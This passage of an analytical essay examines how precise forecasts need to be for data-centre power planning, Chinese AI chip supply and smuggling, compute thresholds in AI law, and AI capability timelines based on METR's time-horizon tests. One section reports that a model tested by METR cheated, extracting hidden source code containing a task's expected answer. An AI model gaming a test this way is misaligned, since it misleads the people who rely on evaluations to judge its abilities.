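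Contracts tell planners only so much, because utilities have to begin planning before developers sign them. A developer normally doesn't sign until it knows what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. Large payments from developers therefore help a planner decide whether to start construction, but are less useful for forecasting demand ten years away.

### What to build anyway

RMI modelled what happens when a utility plans for more data centres than arrive. It based the model on a medium-sized utility in the Midwest and compared two plans for meeting a high demand forecast. In the first, the utility builds enough gas plants for all the expected data centres. In the second, it uses a computer model to find the cheapest mix of gas, solar, batteries and payments to customers who can reduce their use at busy times. RMI then tested each plan against all the forecast data-centre demand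 and against only part of it.

The table gives the approximate cost of generation per kilowatt-hour sold, worked out from the changes and percentages RMI reports.

| What the utility planned | All the expected demand arrives | Only part of it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants for every data centre | 4.9 cents | 6.1 cents |
| The cheapest mix for high demand | 4.7 cents | 5.6 cents |
| The cheapest mix for low demand | Not modelled | 4.6 cents |

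If the utility shares the cost among all its customers, a demand shortfall adds $118 a year to an average household's bill under the gas plan and $94 under the mixed plan. The mixed plan is cheaper whether or not the data centres arrive, so on RMI's assumptions the utility can choose it without a better forecast, but it needs one to decide how much to build. In the low-demand case, a correct forecast saves $700 million a year, or $101 per household.

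The last row has a gap because RMI didn't estimate the cost of building too little. RMI says its model can't adequately represent the delayed connections, lost revenue and weaker local growth that would result, and that overbuilding has been the more common mistake. But a planner can't decide how much to build without some idea of both costs. If too little capacity would also cost $700 million a year, the utility should plan for high demand when its chance is above 50 per cent. If it would cost $2.1 billion, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

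People will disagree about that cost because different people bear it. When a utility builds too little, data-centre developers wait and the area may lose jobs and tax revenue. When it builds too much, households and other businesses pay for years. A regulator who cares mainly about household bills will plan for less than a governor who wants the investment, even if both accept the same forecast. But tight supply can hurt households too. Borenstein's estimate for PJM of 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $210–315 a year for a household using RMI's average of 10,500 kilowatt-hours.

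Contracts can move the cost of overbuilding onto the data centres, but usually not all of it. London Economics puts the useful life of a data centre at about 15 years and that of a gas plant at 30 to 40. A 12-year contract covers about a third of a 35-year plant's life. After that, the utility has to guess whether that customer, or another one, will want the power in the 2040s and 2050s.

E3 (2025), an energy consultancy, says that overestimating demand could leave utilities with stranded plants, while underestimating it could make supply unreliable and congest lines. It advises planners to start from verified data, use a range of scenarios and keep comparing their forecasts with what customers do. The advice is sensible, but it leaves planners to choose what to build for each scenario.

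In every case where RMI's model chose the mix, the utility built at least 4,341 MW of solar, 696 MW of gas and 577 MW of storage by 2030, and arranged for customers to cut up to 1,085 MW of demand when needed. The utility could start by ordering all of that without knowing how many data centres will come. The amounts depend on RMI's cost assumptions and on one region's needs, so another utility would have to run its own model.

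RMI suggests approving the rest in stages. A regulator would first approve plants for demand that the utility has verified, then more as customers sign contracts, pay deposits and start construction. This works well for solar and batteries, which utilities can add in small amounts. It is harder with gas, because a utility that waits for a signed contract may then wait about five years for a turbine. Prices can also rise in the meantime. NextEra's last gas plant, finished in 2022, cost $785 per kilowatt, a third of the price its chief executive quoted in 2025. But the same increase triples the cost of building a plant that turns out not to be needed, which is a reason to wait.

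Planners can also make errors less harmful by getting data centres to use less power when supplies are tight. If a utility builds for 10 GW of data centres and they need 11 GW, a 10 per cent cut at the busiest hours would close the gap. When a shortage forces Texas utilities to disconnect some demand, Senate Bill 6 requires them to cut supply to non-critical large customers connected after 2025. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (2026) warns that much of the benefit is lost if planners leave this flexibility out of their forecasts, because the utility will still build plants for hours when its customers have agreed to use less.

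## How exact must governments' figures on chips and compute be?

Texas could threaten not to connect data centres whose developers didn't answer its questions. The American officials who decide which AI chips China may buy have no similar leverage over smugglers or Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Estimates of China's compute therefore rely on company announcements, court cases and people willing to talk, and the highest are several times the lowest. Governments also use compute figures to decide which AI models need stricter rules and how many chips to buy for their own researchers.

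### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports the same number as an upper limit. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) gives estimates of 300,000 to 400,000 chips from people familiar with Huawei's plans and 200,000 to 300,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

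SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the chips, but too little high-bandwidth memory to finish most of them, so counting only dies would give a much higher estimate of finished chips. Chinese companies still couldn't make the memory in volume in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 2025 chips used new Chinese silicon and how many used leftover dies from the nearly three million that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

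Forecasts for 2026 are even further apart and use different units, so the table converts them to one scale using two ratios. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. Nvidia's newer B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed.

| Forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 | As published | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
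| Institute for Progress, low | 62,000 B300-equivalents | 155,000 |
| Institute for Progress, high | 160,000 B300-equivalents | 400,000 |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million Ascend chips | 600,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million Ascend chips | 1.2 million |

The figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, come from Feith (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The highest forecast is nearly eight times the lowest. Part of the gap depends on the unit used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by peak speed. The 910C's peak speed is, on paper, close to an H100's, so that method would raise McGuire's figures further.

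McGuire made the high case generous by assuming twice the output of the highest public estimate for 2025. Even then, Huawei's output in 2027 would be 2 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. To reach half of Nvidia's output that year, Huawei would have to make about 25 times as many chips as in the high case. Officials who only want to know whether Huawei can match Nvidia by 2027 therefore don't need a better estimate.

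The forecast for the quality of Huawei's chips has already changed. McGuire relied on a company roadmap from September 2025 that put Huawei's first chip to beat Nvidia's H200 at the end of 2027. A year later Huawei said this chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). This is Huawei's own claim, and it doesn't cover how many chips Huawei can make. But anyone who argued for a rule because China would have nothing as good as an H200 before 2028 has to reconsider.

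### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many H100-equivalents smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts with chips that left legitimate suppliers. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or that smugglers allegedly diverted, about half of them in a single case involving the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling. The total behind 300,000 known chips would be 375,000 if they detect 80 per cent and 3 million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and its median estimate by this method is 530,000.

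The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI estimated that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, and that each might have sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied these figures, added the chips that buyers arranged to import themselves, and got a median of 700,000 chips.

It then averaged the two. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only 5.5 times for the combined estimate. Averaging narrows a range like this when the two methods make unrelated errors. These methods rely on some of the same press reports and probably cover some of the same chips, so the combined range may be too narrow.

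Other estimates look similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. As one check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so the agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

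Epoch AI's other figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the world's stock. The high estimate of China's share is therefore only about twice the low one, even though the estimates of smuggling differ by a factor of five.

These totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In November 2026 the United States issued an interim rule to restrict such rentals, according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express. The newspaper also describes a study that found signs of banned Nvidia chips in the published weights of Chinese models. Developers could have smuggled those chips or rented them abroad, and the study doesn't show how many they used.

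### The H200 sales that mostly didn't happen

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. McGuire says the decision came partly from concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Yet the Commerce Department's own estimate of Huawei's output was among the lowest, which made Huawei look like less of a threat. That doesn't seem to have slowed the department down. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

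How much the sales would help China depended on their size. McGuire assumed three million H200s in 2026 and concluded that China would get more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The table shows how that figure of three million shrank.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| McGuire's assumption for 2026 | 3 million |
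| CNAS's estimate of the limit under the January 2026 rule | 900,000 |
| Licences approved by May 2026 | 879,000 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong by November | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia's sales from late July to late October | Fewer than 100,000 |

The figures for applications and approvals come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and include AMD's MI325X, a similar chip. The January rule capped exports at half of what the seller shipped to American customers. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* gives CNAS's estimate of what the cap allowed.

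Chips approved for export had not necessarily been delivered. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government's tables marked the licensed chips "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

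The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. Cases in Epoch AI's list value an H100 at about $25,000, and at that price $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason.

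A forecast of the December decision's effect could therefore have been wrong by a factor of 30, even with perfect information about how many chips Nvidia could make. The main unknown was what Beijing would do. It restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Feith suggests that some buyers may also have been holding out for better American chips, or getting them by other means. McGuire had said that Beijing's refusal of an earlier Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That may still be true, but Beijing kept up its resistance long enough to hold back most of the sales.

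### Which arguments need better figures?

The table below gives the figure that would reverse each of four claims about selling chips to China.

| Claim | Figure that would reverse it | Is it within the published estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei won't make half as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 | 25 times McGuire's high case | No |
| Three million H200s would give China more than Huawei makes in 2026 | Huawei output above 3 million H100-equivalents | No |
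| The 879,000 approved chips would do the same | Huawei output above 879,000 | Yes |
| China got most of its compute legally or made it at home | More than 1.2 million smuggled | Yes, near the top |

The case against very large chip sales to China holds whichever estimate of Huawei's output is right, but the case against sales on the scale Washington approved is less clear. The approved chips would have increased China's end-of-2025 stock by between 31 and 59 per cent, depending on how much smuggling there had been. An official who would accept a 40 per cent increase but not 50 per cent would need a much better estimate of smuggling than anyone has, though I doubt many officials have so sharp a limit in mind.

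Even with smuggled chips included, Epoch AI's highest estimate gives China about an eighth of the world's compute, which is too little to compete. High estimates of smuggling are therefore a better argument for stricter enforcement than for the view, held by some people, that smuggling has made the controls pointless.

Even a precise count of chips would leave officials uncertain about what China can do with them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, which makes the chips harder to use than their specifications suggest. But Chinese developers have done well with little compute. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have 100 to 200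 MW each, while Anthropic will have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026. That is at least 25 times as much as each of those developers, yet he doesn't think the public sees a large gap between their models. American companies have held back some of their best models, so the public doesn't see everything. If such a large difference in compute can go with a modest difference in models, reducing the error in an estimate of China's compute from 50 per cent to 20 wouldn't tell officials much about its AI.

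### Controls that help early and may backfire later

The effect of the controls also depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it comes in the next few years, the controls will have kept China short of compute when it mattered most. If it comes in 2035, Chinese companies will have had 13 years since the first broad controls to build their own chip industry, with a captive market to pay for it. They could then be better off than if they had kept buying from Nvidia.

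Dylan Patel's forecast shows how quickly this might change. He expects the world to have more than 200 GW of AI computing capacity in 2028, with at most 30 GW of it in China. He expects the world to add another 90 to 100 GW in 2029, and thinks China could add 50 GW of that as its new factories start production. The Chinese chips would be worse, so he counts those 50 GW as equivalent to about 20 GW of American ones. Measured in watts, China's share of new capacity would rise from under a tenth to about half in two or three years. He also says it is hard to predict anything more than four years ahead.

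Officials don't need an exact arrival date to use this argument. Suppose controls do 100 units of good if advanced AI arrives before China catches up, and 50 units of harm if it arrives afterwards. They are worth keeping if the chance of an early arrival is above one in three. Officials who put that chance at 40 and 70 per cent would both keep the controls, but one who put it at 20 per cent wouldn't.

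The harm of 50 is harder to justify than any of the probabilities, because nobody knows how much of China's progress the controls cause. Huawei says its AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is consistent with the controls having given Huawei customers, though Beijing's own import restrictions have also done so. Feith argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began before the controls. If China would have built the same industry without the controls, the harm is close to zero and they are worth keeping whenever AI arrives.

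Feith's examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off, but cutting it off may still make a difference. His stronger point is that controls on chipmaking equipment directly slow the industry down. A government worried about 2035 might sell China more chips while keeping strict control of the equipment, since the chip sales would weaken Huawei's hold on its home market without helping it manufacture. The drawback is that China would have more compute now, so this policy would be the wrong choice if advanced AI arrives soon.

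### A legal line at 10^25 FLOP

Lawmakers need compute figures to decide which models to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious dangers, reducing them and reporting serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act, developers should be able to know in advance because they have to plan and reserve compute before a large training run.

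The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models allow estimates of training compute, because nobody can count every operation in a training run. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent, and should record their assumptions.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text). For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can check this against its hardware. If 10,000 H100s run for 26 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they also perform about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. But if they actually averaged 45 per cent, the total is 1.01 × 10^25, which puts the model above the 10^25 threshold.

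If a developer's best estimate is 0.9 × 10^25 with a 30 per cent margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^25. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 31 per cent chance that the model is over the 10^25 line. The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't raise the line to 1.3 × 10^25, so a developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 should still notify the Commission. Further training also counts towards the total. If the developer at 0.9 × 10^25 plans to use 12 per cent more compute to improve the model, it can foresee crossing the line and has two weeks to notify the Commission.

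At the full 30 per cent margin, an estimate is clearly on one side of the 10^25 threshold only if it is below about 0.77 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^25. A developer whose estimate falls between those figures can usually make it more precise easily, because it has records of how many chips it used, for how long and how fast they ran. Outsiders don't have these records and can make much larger errors.

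Mistakes near the threshold matter little for safety, since a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.95 × 10^25. McGuire says the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 30 per cent error equals about two months of growth. The law also allows for compute being a rough guide to danger, by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and letting a developer argue that a model above it isn't one.

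California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, sets its line ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. The example model is so far below this that an error of 30 per cent, or even a factor of ten, wouldn't bring it under either law. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which accountants can measure far more exactly than outsiders can estimate FLOP. A small error that puts a small company over the compute line therefore doesn't subject it to those duties.

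### How many models will cross it?

A regulator that can classify one model correctly may still not know how many to expect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 per cent ranges). Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate, it would be about 45 in 2028, at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch AI counts only notable models, which may explain some of the difference.

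The forecasts matter mostly for staffing. If each model above 10^25 FLOP needed two officials (an invented figure), the Commission would need between 206 and 612 officials. It can hire in stages as notifications arrive, so it doesn't need to choose a number for 2028 now. Many models will also come from the same few developers, and an official can review each developer's safety procedures once.

Lawmakers could make the number of models covered easier to predict by letting the compute threshold rise with the technology. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The disadvantage is that a model can still be dangerous after others have become much larger. The EU kept a fixed threshold but gave the Commission power to change it, while California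 requires a yearly review of its definitions. Both can correct for a poor forecast if they act in time.

### Public computers without a forecast of demand

Governments that buy compute for researchers and small companies have even less evidence of demand, because these users have never been able to buy as much as they want. In January 2025 the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written for the British government, recommended expanding the country's public AI computers at least twentyfold by 2030. That July, the government's *Compute Roadmap* translated this into an increase from 21 to 420 AI exaflops. (An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, here at the low precision that AI uses.) The recommendation was based on the general growth in compute for AI work, not on a count of what British researchers would use.

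Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year. If researchers' needs grow 1.5-fold a year, they will need 7.6 times as much computing by 2030, but at 2.5-fold a year they will need 98 times as much. No plausible survey of researchers could distinguish between those rates, so the target is best understood as a choice about how much to spend. It is less extravagant than it sounds, because if newer chips improve energy efficiency by 40 per cent a year, twenty times the computing will take less than four times the electricity.

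Britain is building in stages, so it can see how busy one machine is before ordering the next. But political decisions have changed the plan more than evidence of demand has. In August 2024 a new government shelved plans for an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government hadn't funded it. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there.

The European Union set the size of its planned AI facilities before asking who wanted to build them. In 2025 the Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It then received 76 proposals for sites in 16 countries. Their backers planned to buy at least three million chips in total, six times as many as five gigafactories would hold.

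This shows that many companies and regions want a gigafactory, but not that they have customers for it. The proposals were not binding, so the three million chips are no better evidence of demand than the 474 GW in Texas's queue. Applications for free time on a public supercomputer have the same weakness, because researchers will ask for more than they would pay for. The Commission would learn more by asking each bidder how much of its capacity customers have already agreed to rent, and at what price.

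## How exact are forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability?

The case for chip controls depended partly on whether advanced AI comes in the next few years or in 2035, and forecasters can't rule out either. They measure today's systems imprecisely and disagree about how fast those systems are improving, which can move a forecast by a year or two. They also define "advanced AI" differently and disagree about whether current progress will lead to it, which can move a forecast by decades.

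### How capable are today's systems?

Many forecasts start from tests by METR, a non-profit that estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on this curve is 50 per cent.

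A model with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

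To locate the crossing point, METR needs plenty of tasks that are slightly too hard for the model, and it is running out of them. In January 2026 it had 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's interval for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was 8.5 to 55 hours. That lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the intervals alone can't show which model handles longer tasks. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

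Cheating makes the estimates even less certain, because the horizon depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scores cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
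|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Running the same tests again wouldn't help much, because most of the difference comes from the scoring rule.

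The success rate matters too. The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar and gives no information about reliability. Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80 per cent success were about a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 per cent, which would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

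Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be unaffected. A bias that differed between short and long tasks would distort the growth rate too, and METR can't rule out such a bias because it has timed people on so few long tasks.

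### How fast are they improving?

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January update, the doubling time is 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The new tasks lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones, including GPT-5's, which rose from 138 minutes to 214.

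Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will have a 50 per cent horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to double 3.8 times. That takes 11 months if it doubles every 89 days, and a little over two years if it doubles every 196 days. The table shows the arrival date for each doubling time, starting from METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 and from both ends of its interval.

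| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | May 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

All the dates in the bottom row have passed. METR's tasks can't show whether a model reached the target on any of those dates, because the target is ten times the longest horizon the tasks can reliably measure.

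Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the growth rate. The Mythos interval spans 2.7 doublings, which is 8 months of progress at the fastest rate and 17 months at the slowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success instead of failure adds at least 4.6 doublings, or between 1 and 2.5 years of progress at those rates.

Recent evidence favours the faster rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributes this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

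METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A capability ten years away at the old pace would be five years away at double the pace, 7.7 years away at 1.3 times the pace, and 3.3 years away at three times the pace.

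METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, and is confident that faster growth in compute isn't the cause. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace could keep rising, but if the pace depends on spending, it will slow when spending does. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

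Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and with good reason. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 per cent faster, as Sarma and colleagues report.

### What counts as arrival?

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work, but 69 years is a long time for that, so part of the gap probably comes from how people respond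 to the two questions.

Changing the wording of a question can also move the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Researchers' forecasts shifted by about as much in the year after the 2022 survey, in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060.

Some forecasters predict when a company will first have a system with a given ability, while others predict when such systems will change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into large productivity gains. A forecast of human-level AI in 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

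Some researchers object that artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't a single threshold, so asking when it will arrive makes no sense. AI's abilities are uneven, and a system can write software like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. One group has tried to measure progress by scoring models on ten areas of human cognition, with 100 per cent matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57 per cent. A straight line through those scores reaches 100 per cent in early 2029. That date would be too early if the remaining abilities are harder to develop than the first ones were, and current systems are especially weak at long-term memory.

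Sarma and colleagues reply that the question still makes sense if AGI means doing *all* tasks as well as a human expert, because an AI's abilities can be uneven and still all eventually pass that level. The date remains hard to predict, though, since it depends on whichever ability comes last. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of areas could be close to AGI or far from it. Much of what people worry about, such as AI putting many people out of work, might also happen before a system can do everything an expert can. Forecasts of particular abilities avoid some of these problems, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several abilities instead of one threshold.

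### Does the trend lead to advanced AI?

Extending METR's trend to horizons of a month or a year doesn't show that a model could then do a researcher's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, while real work often involves other people and changing goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

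Naam compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it pays are new to each project, and an expert who knows the work might finish up to ten times faster. If that explains a factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains between the benchmark and real work. At METR's doubling times, that would delay a forecast by 5 to 13 months.

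A constant gap would therefore change long-range forecasts little. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If real work follows a slower trend, the delay grows with the length of the forecast. His evidence covers only a few months at one company, too short a period to establish a new trend.

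The larger dispute is whether current methods can produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects it in the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from more compute with today's methods. A second camp thinks developers also need new ideas. Its more optimistic members expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and its sceptics expect it in the 2050s or later. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan.

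Forecasters who base their models on compute face a similar problem. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford as much computing as the human brain seems to need. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose two forecasters' estimates of the training compute needed for AGI differ by a factor of 1,000. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at that pace their dates for AGI would be only four or five years apart. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the dates would be about 20 years apart. Better measurements of today's models wouldn't settle how much compute AGI needs.

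### What forecasters now expect

The forecasts below use different definitions, so only part of the difference between their dates comes from disagreement about AI. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Toby Ord is a philosopher who studies large-scale risks. The expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, and its dates are as of July 2026.

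| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
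| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The condition in the last row makes that forecast look earlier than it is. The institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 is half that, or roughly 40 per cent. The figure is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that AI will meet his own definition by 2050 is more than twice as high.

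Even so, his forecast is far from exact. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have happened by then. His 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years from now. Their medians are eight years apart, but both allow for advanced AI arriving within a few years or taking more than two decades. The forecasts may still support different choices, because they give those outcomes different probabilities.

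The experts also disagree about narrower events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. The problems and the deadline are precisely defined, so different readings of the question can't explain much of that gap.

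### How the forecasts have moved and scored

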